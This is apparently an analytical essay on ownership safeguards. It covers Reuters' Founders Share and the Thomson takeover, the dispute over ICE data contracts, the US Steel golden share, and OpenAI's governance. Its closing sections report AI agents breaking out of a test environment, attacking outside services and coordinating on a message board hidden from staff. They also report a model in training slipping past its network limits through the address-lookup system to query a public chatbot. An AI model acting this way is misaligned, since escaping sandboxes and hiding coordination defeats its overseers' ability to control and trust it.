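That answer does not really meet her point, because it would work just as well for another buyer. Whenever the agency's owner was short of money, a richer company could say that a sale would secure the resources the fifth principle requires. Only the trustees' opinion of that buyer and the promises they could extract would be left to keep the next buyer out. Those are worth something, but they give much less certainty than a limit that applies to everybody.

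The trustees' defenders can reply that a rule nobody may ever relax could destroy what it protects. If the only buyer able to keep 2,400 journalists employed were a family company, a rigid 15% limit would block the purchase and leave the agency independent but failing. This reply is stronger the closer Reuters was to failing.

### Was Reuters going "down the drain"?

Ellemann-Jensen's description of what would have followed a refusal fits 2003 much better than 2007. Reuters' shares had fallen to 148p during the earlier crisis, but they had more than tripled by May 2007, before the approach became public. Richard Harrington, Thomson's chief executive, spoke of Reuters' "remarkable resurgence" in Thomson Corporation's *Thomson-Reuters Conference Call* (2007), and Glocer reported that American revenue had grown by 10% or 11% in twelve months.

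Nelson Graves, a former Reuters journalist, replied to the interview in The Baron by quoting the company's results for the first half of 2007, in which Glocer announced the strongest six months of sales in more than five years. Graves suggested that survival became the reason for the sale only in hindsight. David Ure, the former executive director, also disputed the story about the paintings. He wrote to The Baron that Reuters had sold them and its Fleet Street headquarters early in Glocer's time, well before the Thomson deal, as part of a recovery under new management.

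The share price and sales figures suggest that Reuters was recovering. They are better evidence than the executives' remarks on the day, because executives announcing a merger have reason to flatter both companies. But Reuters was not necessarily secure. On the same call, Glocer described it as "a bit sub-scale" in the United States and said that it had always struggled to win business from investment managers. It also depended heavily on banks, and the worst of the financial crisis came within months of the deal's completion in April 2008. The trustees could not have known about the crisis in May 2007, but they could have worried about how Reuters would fare alone in the next downturn.

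Ure himself thought the sale may well have been the right course. *Thomson and Reuters*, a later comment piece in The Baron, accuses the new owners of brutal cost-cutting but concedes that Thomson may have been the only suitor with enough cash.

The evidence supports the trustees' decision as a judgement about long-term competition, but not as a rescue. This affects how to judge their bargaining, because trustees facing a collapse have to take the offer in front of them. Reuters could have carried on for some time, so its trustees were in a position to hold out for better terms.

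The larger group had more money to spend on news, but the argument about resources left out that news became a smaller part of what its managers had to think about. Reuters had about 16,000 employees, of whom 2,400, or 15%, worked in news and media. They made up 5% of the combined workforce of 48,000. James Harding, business editor of The Times, wrote that the deal moved the company away from its roots in journalism and towards financial analytics, according to Talking Biz News' *Reuters moving away from journalism*.

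### What Woodbridge promised

The trustees exempted Woodbridge from both the 15% and the 30% rules for as long as the Thomson family controlled it. Thomson Reuters' *Exhibit 99.9*, a draft of the contract between them, records the exchange: the trustees would make Woodbridge an Approved Person, and Woodbridge would use its votes to support the principles. Under the terms announced in 2007, and later described by the trustees, Woodbridge undertook to:

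- use its best endeavours as a shareholder to make the group comply with the principles
- tell the trustees before each shareholder vote whether and how it would vote
- accept binding international arbitration if the trustees objected to its voting plans and the two sides could not agree, with the meeting deferred until the dispute was over
- call a shareholders' meeting at the trustees' request if the Canadian parent refused to call one
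- not buy so many shares that either parent company ceased to be publicly traded
- make its affiliates, including family members who owned shares, follow the same terms
- not transfer shares to anyone who had not agreed to support the principles, unless the trustees consented

A buyer who agreed to support the principles would satisfy the transfer rule without the trustees' consent. But the promise would not make that buyer an Approved Person, so a buyer of 15% or more would still face the trustees' extra votes. The articles therefore provide most of the protection, and the contract adds a check on smaller sales.

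The same applies to an attempt to buy Woodbridge itself. The exemption ends if the family loses control of Woodbridge, so the holding company's 70% of Thomson Reuters would become an unapproved stake.

If Woodbridge's holding fell to 35% or below, the trustees would regain their pre-takeover power to pass or defeat any resolution when an unapproved person sought 30%.

The takeover also produced the hundredfold vote. The British parent was to keep the old rule that forced anyone with 15% to sell the excess. For the Canadian parent, the lawyers devised a share that would multiply everybody else's votes, to give much the same protection under Canadian law. The 2007 announcement proposed a multiplier of one million and the 2008 draft articles set it at one hundred, but either figure leaves a 40% holder powerless in most votes.

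### What 70% leaves

In 2013 Ellemann-Jensen described the new position as "basically the same situation" as the old one. FitzGerald had gone further in 2007, calling the protections more precise and more sustainable than before. But the announcement they were both defending stated plainly that the trustees' voting rights in a change of control would change.

Those rights have shrunk further since, because Woodbridge's share of the company has grown from 55% in 2013 to about 70% now. Thomson Reuters has spent heavily on share buybacks, and whenever Woodbridge sells less than its proportionate part, its percentage rises. The 2007 terms did not cap Woodbridge's stake so long as the company stayed publicly traded.

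When Woodbridge held 53%, a Control Notice would have given the trustees about 41m votes for every 100m shares on a special resolution. With Woodbridge at 70%, above the two-thirds threshold, a notice would give them none. This change required no amendment to the Founders Share.

The trustees' old voting power is therefore unlikely to return soon. On the March 2026 share count, Woodbridge would have to sell about 157m shares, roughly half its holding, to come down to 35%. Those shares were worth some $15 billion at the end-of-February price in the 2025 annual report from Thomson Reuters. A trust set up by Kenneth Thomson, who died in 2006, holds the family's interest in Woodbridge, with a Canadian bank's trust company as trustee. According to the March 2026 circular from Thomson Reuters, the trustee must approve very substantial sales of the company's shares.

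The share now carries only the list of consent rights and votes that are inactive while Woodbridge is in control. Neither limits how Woodbridge chooses the board, so the trustees have only Woodbridge's contract to rely on for that.

Suppose Woodbridge planned to elect directors who wanted Reuters to give favourable coverage to the family's other investments. It would first have to tell the trustees how it meant to vote. The trustees would notify Woodbridge that the vote conflicted with the principles, and the two sides would try to reach a settlement. If they failed, they would go to arbitration, and the company would postpone the meeting until the tribunal had ruled.

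This procedure protects the trustees quite well while it lasts, because the existing directors stay in office. But the tribunal makes the decision, whereas under a Control Notice the trustees' opinion is final. The trustees would have to persuade the tribunal that a particular slate of directors violated a principle written in very general terms. Woodbridge could reply that the nominees had promised to respect the principles, as every director must, and the tribunal might find it hard to condemn them for things they had not yet done.

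Delaying a meeting also helps only when the danger comes from the vote. If directors already in office were the problem, postponing an election would keep them there. An owner can also greatly influence a company without voting. Woodbridge can tell the chairman and its own representatives on the board its views, and the duty to give notice does not cover conversations.

The trustees also cannot punish a breach by withdrawing their approval, because they have irrevocably designated Woodbridge an Approved Person for as long as the family controls it. They have kept some influence over the contract, since any amendment needs their signature, and the parties rewrote it in 2016 and 2018.

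The principles are probably better protected against outside buyers than they were before 2008. Reuters then had thousands of shareholders who might all accept a good price, and only the trustees could have stopped the sale. An outside buyer now has to deal with a family that has promised to support the principles. Geoff Beattie, who ran Woodbridge, correctly told investors in 2007 that the trustees had gained "an ally". Protection against the family itself is weaker, and there is no public sign that the trustees have ever taken Woodbridge to arbitration.

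### Cancelling the second share

In June 2009 Glocer announced that the group would end its London and Nasdaq listings and bring everything under the Canadian parent. He said that trading on four exchanges split the market for the shares and put off some large investors.

Michael Reupke, a former editor-in-chief, noticed that the plan included redeeming and cancelling the Founders Share in the British company. He wrote that this share was the only tool the trustees had "to do anything whatever", according to The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009). David Schlesinger, then editor-in-chief, correctly replied that each parent company had its own Founders Share, so the other would remain. Glocer told staff that the trustees had indicated their support, and the company went ahead with the plan in September.

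Reupke's worry was partly justified. If the British company's final articles followed the 2007 terms, they contained the last version of the rule that made a shareholder with 15% sell down. After September 2009 the trustees had only the hundredfold vote against such a buyer, and that works only if most of the other shareholders oppose the buyer. Giving up the sell-down rule was a modest concession, since neither rule was likely to matter while the family kept its majority.

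The trustees' company took the Thomson Reuters name in the same month, and the principles became the Thomson Reuters Trust Principles.

### The sale to Blackstone

A large part of the case for the takeover was that it joined Reuters' news to a much larger financial data business. Ten years later Thomson Reuters sold most of that business. On 1 October 2018 a group led by the private equity firm Blackstone bought 55% of the Financial & Risk division for about $17 billion. The Canada Pension Plan's investment board and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, invested alongside Blackstone. Thomson Reuters kept 45% of the new company, Refinitiv, and returned about $10 billion to its shareholders, most of it to the Thomson family.

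This sale put Reuters news at risk because the division being sold had been its route to the financial customers who paid for it. Reuters would have lost its main internal buyer and remained in a group that sold mostly legal and tax information. The 30-year news contract addressed this by replacing the internal arrangement with a commercial one that runs to 2048. The trustees also gained the right to refuse a sale of Reuters itself, but they accepted narrower principles and gave up some of their say over the rest of the group.

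The trustees may not have been able to veto the sale. The consent rights in the 2008 draft covered mergers and some reorganisations, and a cash sale of part of a division is not clearly either. But on the day the sale closed, the company also amended its articles, the deed with the press associations and the Woodbridge agreement, according to a Thomson Reuters filing. It could not have changed the protected parts of the articles without the trustees, and their support must have been useful because it was selling a business built on the Reuters name.

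The trustees said the outcome improved the "operational, editorial and commercial prospects" of Reuters. They were judging their own deal, but the terms support their judgment better than they did in 2007. In the takeover they gave up a hard limit on ownership and received promises about future conduct, while in 2018 they received a definite right of refusal and a fee that somebody else has to pay.

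The value of that bargain now depends on whether an independent customer renews the contract when it expires. In January 2021 Thomson Reuters and Blackstone's group sold Refinitiv to the London Stock Exchange Group in return for its shares. Thomson Reuters had sold all the shares it received by May 2024, so it has no stake in the company that pays the fee.

### The 2026 return of capital

In 2026 Thomson Reuters paid out $605 million, the last of the money from those share sales. The company's circular to shareholders states that the payment did not need the trustees' approval. Shareholders voted for the plan on 28 April, and an Ontario court approved it two days later (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

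The company was right about the payment, because nothing on the consent list covers an ordinary distribution of cash. Its position is doubtful on the temporary class of voting shares, which the plan created for investors who opted out, usually for tax reasons. On the literal wording of the articles, that class did need consent.

The company may have reasoned that these were effectively common shares. They ranked equally with the existing ones and were due to exist only while the plan's steps were carried out, starting at 3:01 a.m. on the day it took effect. It is also possible that the trustees knew about the plan and saw no reason to object, since it posed no threat to Reuters.

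Even so, the company had decided on its own that it did not need consent, and the court process could have made that decision hard to contest. A judge made an interim order without notice to anyone else. It set the meeting's quorum at two people entitled to vote and prevailed over the articles wherever they conflicted, so it might have overridden the Founders Share's own quorum rule. The trustees could still have filed an appearance and argued against the plan at the final hearing, but only if they had been following the case.

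A judge who heard the trustees' objections would probably not approve a plan that stripped the share of its rights. But the episode suggests that the trustees need to read the company's routine paperwork, because the company is the first to decide whether to ask them.

### Every known use of the share

The trustees are not known to have cast the hundredfold vote, issued a Control Notice or used their votes to defeat a resolution. The invocations on record are threats, refusals and consents, and the evidence for the consents is much stronger. The table also includes changes to the trustees' contracts, which needed their signature but did not use the share, and the one recent transaction that arguably should have gone to them.

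| Date | Event | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2007, undated | Trustees refuse to relax the 15% limit in the face of "attacks" | Refusal | The trustees' own claim, which names no attacker |
| May 1988 | Murdoch exceeds the limit on A shares, and Reuters buys the excess stake | Threat | Press reports of the breach, but only a second-hand account of the threat |
| Early 1998 | Reuters' new parent company issues its own Founders Share | Consent on terms | Inferred, since the plan presumably needed the trustees |
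| May 2007 to April 2008 | Thomson takes over Reuters, and Woodbridge becomes an Approved Person | Consent on terms | Company filings and the trustees' statements |
| September 2009 | The British parent cancels its Founders Share | Consent on terms | Company filings |
| October 2013 | Ellemann-Jensen says he would recommend using the share to block a sale of the newsroom | Warning, with no sale proposed | Interview in The Baron |
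| November 2016 | New deed with the press associations, and a revised Woodbridge agreement | Contract change | Filing by Thomson Reuters |
| October 2018 | Blackstone's group buys 55% of the financial business, and the trustees gain a consent right over Reuters | Consent on terms | Company filings and the trustees' statements |
| December 2020 | A Swiss subsidiary joins the Reuters Support Agreement | Contract change | Company filing |
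| 2021 | Revised deed drops the New Zealand press association | Contract change | Company filing |
| April to May 2026 | Thomson Reuters returns $605 million to shareholders | None, according to the company | Company circular, though the articles arguably required consent for the temporary shares |

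## Disputes over conduct that the share did not reach

Every known use of the Founders Share has concerned the ownership or structure of Thomson Reuters. The longest public argument about the company in recent years has been over its sales to the US authorities that arrest and deport immigrants. Former Reuters journalists, a Canadian trade union and some of the company's employees have objected to this business since 2018.

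The main product is CLEAR, an online database that combines billions of public and commercial records into profiles of individual people. Police forces and financial firms use it for investigations. A related service lets customers search more than 20 billion scans of vehicle licence plates, according to LawNext (2026). A subsidiary, Thomson Reuters Special Services, also sells monitoring and analysis to the government. The news agency has no part in this work, though the subsidiary has Reuters in its name.

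### The contracts

The dispute started over a fairly small contract. Early in 2018 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, chose the subsidiary to monitor 500,000 identities a month for new arrests and other activity. The contract was worth $6.7 million over five years, according to The Baron's *ICE contract does no harm to Reuters* (2018).

Estimates of the total business vary because people count different contracts. The Intercept, an investigative news site, put it at close to $30 million in 2018. Kerber and Dang (2021), reporting for Reuters, found ICE contracts worth at least $17.4 million. In *The Risk Multiplier* (2026), an April memo to investors, the union behind the shareholder campaign, BCGEU, counted contracts with the whole department potentially worth $60 million.

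The biggest agreement came in September 2026, when ICE arranged to buy up to $125 million of data and analysis over five years. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* that the agency wants to monitor a million people and identify criminal behaviour before it happens. The subsidiary was the only bidder. By the end of November ICE had ordered about $27.65 million of work, according to Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services*.

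Thomson Reuters says it forbids customers to use CLEAR to find immigrants without criminal records and deport them solely because of their immigration status. According to The Baron's *U.S. Plans to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 million* (2026), the company told reporters that it enforces this ban and that its products support investigations into crimes such as human trafficking and fraud. Outsiders can't check how well the ban works because the company does not publish the results of its customer audits. LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE, Part 2* (2026) reports that the company would not say whether it limits ICE's use of CLEAR. The ban mentions only CLEAR, but the September agreement was designed to also cover analysts, data scientists and risk scores, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*.

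### The trustees' answer in 2018

In March 2018 Stephen Somerville, who chaired the Reuter Society, an association of former staff, wrote to the trustees about the first contract. He asked them to review its possible effect on Reuters' reputation for impartiality and raised the danger of reprisals against its journalists abroad. Kim Williams, then the trustees' chairman, replied in June that they had discussed the contract at their latest meeting and questioned senior editors. The trustees were satisfied that nobody had tried to influence the newsroom and that its integrity and independence were "undiminished".

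The trustees were probably right on that point. The Intercept called Reuters' reporting on immigration "unflinching" even while attacking Reuters' parent company. Reuters journalists have also covered the shareholder campaign against the parent.

But Somerville had asked about more than interference. Reporters can be free to write what they like and still lose sources who connect the name Reuters with a deportation agency. Rodney Pinder, a former correspondent who had run a charity for journalists' safety, argued this to the editor-in-chief, Stephen Adler. Adler replied that the subsidiary was entirely separate and that nobody outside the newsroom could see its unpublished work. Williams did not mention reputation or safety in his letter, or say that he had heard from anybody who managed the contract.

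The trustees could have taken a broader view, because in June 2018 all five Trust Principles still applied to the whole group. Ellemann-Jensen had told The Baron that the trustees accepted Thomson in 2007 partly because they were guaranteed this. The second principle, which the later changes did not alter, requires Thomson Reuters to preserve its integrity. A critic could fairly question whether selling data for mass arrests is consistent with that requirement.

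The trustees could reasonably have replied that the newspaper owners of 1941 were writing about honest news, and that nothing in their text helps decide whether a lawful contract with an elected government is wrong. They could have added that publicly condemning US immigration policy might damage the reputation for freedom from bias that they are supposed to protect.

The principles are vague enough for the company to cite them too. When the campaign group Privacy International complained about the contracts, Stephen Rubley, who ran the subsidiary, referred it to the Trust Principles, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters defends its work for ICE* (2018). The Intercept pointed out that the principles contain nothing for or against such sales, and that the fifth requires the company to spare no effort to expand its services.

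Williams' letter is the trustees' only known response to the immigration contracts. In July 2026, when The Baron reported the plan for the $125 million agreement, it could cite nothing more recent. Stephen Toope had by then been chair for more than six months.

### The shareholder votes

The British Columbia General Employees' Union, a small investor in Thomson Reuters, began pressing the company about ICE in 2019. It has taken four proposals to a vote:

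| Year | What the union asked for | Votes in favour | Support among shareholders other than Woodbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A report on human rights abuses that the ICE contracts might enable | About half the 2021 figure | 30% |
| 2021 | A similar report | 19% | More than 70% |
| 2025 | AI rules in line with UN human rights standards, and a review of whether the Trust Principles suit AI risks | 4.87% | About 20% |
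| 2026 | An independent assessment of how police and immigration agencies use the products | Just over 3% | Roughly 13% to 17% (estimate) |

The last figure is an estimate because David Thomson, the chairman, gave only overall results at the meeting on 10 June 2026. He said that more than 92% of the shares had voted, according to the Thomson Reuters (2026) transcript, so Woodbridge's 70% of the shares would have been about 76% of the votes. The union's roughly 3% came from the remaining votes.

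In 2021 most independent shareholders voted for the union's proposal to review Thomson Reuters' ICE contracts, but it failed because Woodbridge, which then held about 68% of the shares, voted against it, according to The Hill's *Majority of independent shareholders vote to review Thomson Reuters’ ICE contracts*.

The vote had some effect. In 2022 Thomson Reuters adopted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are standards for how companies should find and reduce the harm they do to people. It now carries out a company-wide human rights assessment every three years, but it did not give up its ICE contracts.

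The union probably lost votes later because of this concession. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it opposed the 2026 proposal because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk, according to CP24's *Shareholder challenge to Thomson Reuters over ICE contracts wins only slim support*. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance consultant, thought investors either considered the proposal unnecessary or did not want a confrontation with the Trump administration.

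The board gave a similar reason for opposing it. It called another assessment "duplicative", since the company had completed its second one in 2025, and argued that CLEAR is an investigative product and not a surveillance tool. The union replied that the 2025 assessment came before the immigration raids in Minneapolis that winter. It also complained that the company had published only a few general points from the 2022 assessment, none of them about law enforcement. The union had the stronger argument, because an unpublished assessment gives investors little to rely on. The board also did not directly address the union's main concern, the risk of combining the company's data with other firms' surveillance systems.

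Nobody mentioned the trustees at the 2026 meeting, although Woodbridge must tell them in advance how it will vote. There is no public sign that the trustees objected to Woodbridge's vote on any of the union's proposals.

The union's 2021 proposal would have passed if Woodbridge had been an unapproved holder, because the trustees could then have used the share's hundredfold vote. For every 100m shares, Woodbridge had about 68m, and the reported percentages imply that other shareholders cast roughly 25m votes, about 17.5m of them in favour. The trustees would have added a hundred votes for each of those 25m, cast the same way, and none for Woodbridge's 68m. Support would then have been about 1,770m votes out of 2,590m, or 68% instead of 19%. The trustees had no such votes because they had approved Woodbridge as an owner, a decision that had nothing to do with selling data. Even then, the union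 was requesting only a report.

### The employees' protest

In the winter of 2025–26 federal agents made thousands of arrests around Minneapolis and shot and killed two people. Some staff at Thomson Reuters' large office in the suburb of Eagan feared that ICE was using the company's products against their neighbours. On 20 February the Committee to Restore Trust sent management a letter with about 170 signatures, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. Poynter reported that the group wanted to know the status of the company's contracts with ICE and how the company oversaw the use of its products. Several Reuters journalists signed the letter.

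Management replied within five days, praising the employees' courage, and later held listening sessions and a company-wide meeting. It also shut down discussion of the contracts on an internal platform. The employees had particularly objected to a $22.8 million licence plate contract that was due to end in May. ICE extended the service through November, and then bought as much as six more months.

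On 20 March the company fired Billie Little, a senior legal editor who had helped to organise the letter. She sued, alleging retaliation. In its answer to the court, Thomson Reuters said she had disclosed confidential information and misused its systems (Ginsburg, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Is Profiting Off of ICE'S Reign of Terror*). In August the company was still contesting the case.

A second dispute came closer to the trustees' responsibilities because it involved the news agency. Evan Jacoby, a temporary podcast producer at Reuters, had joined an online chat with the organisers but did not sign the letter. Reuters investigated whether he had helped to leak it and took no disciplinary action. According to his union, NewsGuild of NY (2026), a manager who had told him the company planned to hire him full-time then told him it would not renew his contract. The union filed a retaliation charge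 with the federal labour board in May.

If the union is right, the parent's commercial interests affected a staffing decision in the newsroom, which is a more direct threat to Reuters' independence than the contracts are. But the trustees do not judge individual cases, and their right to be consulted covers only the editor-in-chief and the senior business leader. There is no public record of anyone taking either dismissal to them.

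In August the committee urged Thomson Reuters to stop doing business with ICE until "an independent board" had audited how the agency used its data. The statement, quoted in *Thomson Reuters Employees Demand That ICE “Leave Our Cities”* (Ginsburg 2026), does not mention the trustees. Thomson Reuters already pays for the trustees, who are an independent board, but the employees evidently did not see the audit as the trustees' job.

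### Did the company concede the point?

In the text supporting its 2025 proposal, the union wrote that Thomson Reuters had "acknowledged the unsuitability of the Trust Principles to govern human rights risk". The text appears in *Amend AI governance framework to align with UNGPs at Thomson Reuters corp*, an entry in the shareholder proposal database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network. If true, this would be an important admission, but the union did not quote the company or say when it made the admission.

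An earlier proposal may explain the claim. PRI's *Human Rights Risk Assessment at Thomson Reuters Deutschland GmbH* records that it asked the board to review whether the Trust Principles were an appropriate way to manage human rights risk, or whether the UN principles would be better. The proposal is marked as withdrawn. The board was to publish its findings in the 2021 annual report, so the withdrawal may well have been part of the agreement under which the company adopted the UN principles in 2022.

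The company's behaviour since then fits the union's account. In 2018 Rubley answered a human rights complaint by citing the Trust Principles, whereas the board now cites the UN principles. But the company could adopt a second set of standards without admitting that the first was unsuitable. The union itself says that the company's ethics principles for data and AI still refer to the Trust Principles. The board also opposed the 2025 proposal, which would have required it to examine this question and publish the answer. The union may be accurately describing a private conversation, but there is no public evidence that the company conceded the point.

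### Breakingviews

The trustees have also had difficulty with conduct inside the news agency. Thomson Reuters bought the financial commentary service Breakingviews in 2009, and its columnists are paid to have opinions, although Reuters is supposed to be free from bias. When Barry May of The Baron asked about this in 2013, Ellemann-Jensen said the trustees had been discussing it "from the very beginning".

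He accepted that there was a case against the service, since by its nature it was "not neutral at all". On his visits to Reuters offices he had also gathered that it sometimes caused problems, because readers could struggle to tell the commentary from the news. But every newspaper publishes opinion, and the trustees could see that presenting views had become part of the news business. A printed newspaper can put its opinions on a separate page, though he thought this was much harder for Reuters.

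He said the trustees had "not reached any conclusion", and he did not think the problem was serious enough to demand one. He thought it was good to keep the debate open.

The trustees could read everything that Breakingviews, the Reuters opinion service, published, but they had no agreed meaning for "freedom from bias". The phrase could mean that every item must be neutral, a rule Breakingviews breaks every day, or that Reuters must not take sides in its news reports, which would allow a clearly labelled opinion service. The second reading is more sensible for a modern news company, but the trustees apparently never adopted it as a formal position.

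The trustees also had no deadline. A deal that needs their consent cannot go ahead while they are undecided, but the company did not need their consent to keep publishing Breakingviews, so the service continued. They would have a stronger position if a similar purchase came up today, because since 2018 they have been able to refuse a material acquisition in the Reuters business. But they could not use that right to close the service after the purchase.

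### Ownership triggers and conduct triggers

Reuters could establish Murdoch's breach in 1988 by counting his A shares, because holding more than 15% of the class broke the rule. Nobody had to show that he wanted to slant the news, or that a holding of his size would let him.

The Founders Share has ownership triggers, which take effect when somebody's holding reaches 15% or 30%. It has no conduct trigger, a rule that would take effect if the company did something contrary to the Trust Principles. The consent rights cover specific transactions, such as selling Reuters, but not what the rest of the group sells or to whom.

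A conduct trigger based on the principles would be much harder to apply. Someone would have to decide what "integrity" requires of a data business, and reasonable trustees could disagree. The business with ICE also grew through contracts, renewals and extensions, and it is hard to say which of them would have breached the principles. A test based on financial importance would not have helped, because even the $125 million agreement is worth at most $25 million a year to a company that LawNext valued at about $39 billion.

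The trustees would also be less likely to hear of a breach, because they would rely on managers to report their own decisions or on outsiders to complain. The Reuter Society's 2018 complaint is the only documented complaint about the group's conduct that the trustees answered.

Applying the ownership rules takes judgement too. The board may have to decide whether two shareholders are acting together, and in 2007 the trustees had to judge whether Thomson was a suitable owner. Thomson's bid forced them to make that decision in public and within weeks, but nothing has forced them to decide whether Breakingviews is compatible with the principles.

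Some rules about conduct are also easy to check. For example, the trustees can refuse a lower fee in the LSEG news contract, and anyone reading the contract can tell whether the fee has gone down. Thomson Reuters could similarly agree not to sign any contract with an immigration agency until it had published an independent assessment, and the trustees could enforce that without deciding what integrity requires.

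Without a clear test of this kind, a right to refuse the ICE contracts would probably have made no difference in 2018. The trustees considered the contract, judged it only by its effect on the newsroom, and found nothing wrong.

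## Special powers that can halt a company's operations

Unlike the Founders Share, two American arrangements made in 2025 apply to everyday business decisions. The US government can stop US Steel from closing a mill, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, can stop the release of an AI model.

### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, agreed to buy US Steel in 2023. President Joe Biden blocked the deal on national security grounds in January 2025, and President Donald Trump allowed it that June. In return, the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share. According to the companies' joint announcement, US Steel needs the consent of the president, or of someone the president designates, to:

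- cut the investment promised in the agreement, about $11 billion by 2028
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home outside the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- make a material purchase of a competing American business
- take certain decisions on closing or idling its existing American plants, on trade and labour, and on buying materials abroad

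The government can also appoint one independent director. Trump controls the share while in office, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over afterwards. The president of the United Steelworkers union called this "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

Legally, these are consent rights like those of the Reuters trustees, but they also cover decisions that managers normally make themselves, such as how much to invest and which plants to run.

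### Granite City

The share had its first test within three months. Granite City Works, a plant in Illinois with about 800 workers, had two idle blast furnaces and was processing steel slabs from other mills. In early September 2025 US Steel told the workers that the plant would stop processing slabs in November but that they would stay on the payroll.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and told him the administration would use the golden share to prevent this. On 19 September the company announced that it would keep supplying slabs to the plant. There is no public record of a formal refusal of consent, so this was a threat, like the one the trustees are supposed to have made to Murdoch. The evidence for it is much better, because the press reported it at the time.

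US Steel could have argued that its plan for Granite City fell outside the rule on closing and idling, because it was not dismissing the workers or selling the site. But it had little to gain from a legal dispute with a government that also sets the tariffs on its foreign competitors. The share was probably effective there partly because the government held it.

In December 2025 US Steel announced that it would restart one of the blast furnaces, citing customer demand. That went further than the government had asked, so little of the credit belongs to the share, although the plant would probably have been harder to revive if it had stopped work in November.

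The case was unusually easy to judge because hundreds of workers knew about the plan two months ahead and anybody at the plant could tell whether slabs were arriving. The president also had an obvious political reason to keep a mill open. A holder whose job was to stop a profitable activity would have less public support and would find it harder to learn what was happening.

### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

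OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

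Although a 26% stake would not normally let a shareholder choose a company's board, the Foundation also holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and remove them at any time. By contrast, the Reuters trustees can keep out a new owner but cannot choose directors under the present one. Anthropic also has an outside body that acts by appointing directors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

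The power to choose directors gives the Foundation great influence over time, but it is a clumsy way to stop one training run. The Foundation would have to dismiss the board, appoint another and wait for the new directors to instruct the managers. At the time of the reorganisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. With that overlap, if the company's directors wanted to press ahead with a dangerous model, most of the people able to replace them would be company directors themselves.

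### The safety committee and the attorneys general

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act more directly, by halting the release of a new system that it finds unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led the committee when it was set up in 2024 but left it within months, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns range from weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

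This power became more than an internal rule in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to oppose the reorganisation. They agreed not to do so in return for undertakings, including these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
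- The committee remains part of the Foundation and can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receive its information on safety.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

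The rule for directors is much stronger than the "due regard" that Thomson Reuters' directors owe the Trust Principles. The undertakings also partly address Nicholas Lyell's complaint that no outsider could enforce the 1941 trust, because they were made directly to two public officials.

One of those officials, California attorney general Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit can punish a company and change its future behaviour, but it comes too late to stop the training run that caused the harm.

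The committee's power also has a gap, because the undertakings mention halting a release but not halting training or internal use. The committee might be able to stop those under its general power to require safety measures, though OpenAI could dispute that. OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 all happened before release, while it was training or testing models.

### The August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents had also attacked four other services and spent months collaborating through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. An overseer who depended on the staff for information would not have known about the message board either.

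OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company responded to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It let the jobs resume one by one as it checked them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

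OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The promise may not have caused the two-week pause. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. It gave no dates for the pause, but on 18 August it described it in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it began by 4 August, before the conclusion that should have triggered it. The break-in is the more likely cause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini.

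OpenAI also did not stop all work on Astra. Many jobs stayed on hold until they could move to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could defend this because it had only preliminary evidence that the model was at the Critical level. But OpenAI was itself deciding whether the condition of its promise had been met, and it was rewriting the policy at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). James Callaghan's 1984 objection that people who drop one promise can drop the next applies here too.

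### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet, although it was meant to have no live access. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and its permitted search tool had failed. It then found that the system for looking up internet addresses could reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first sent a test question about the capital of France, and when that worked, it sent 18 more.

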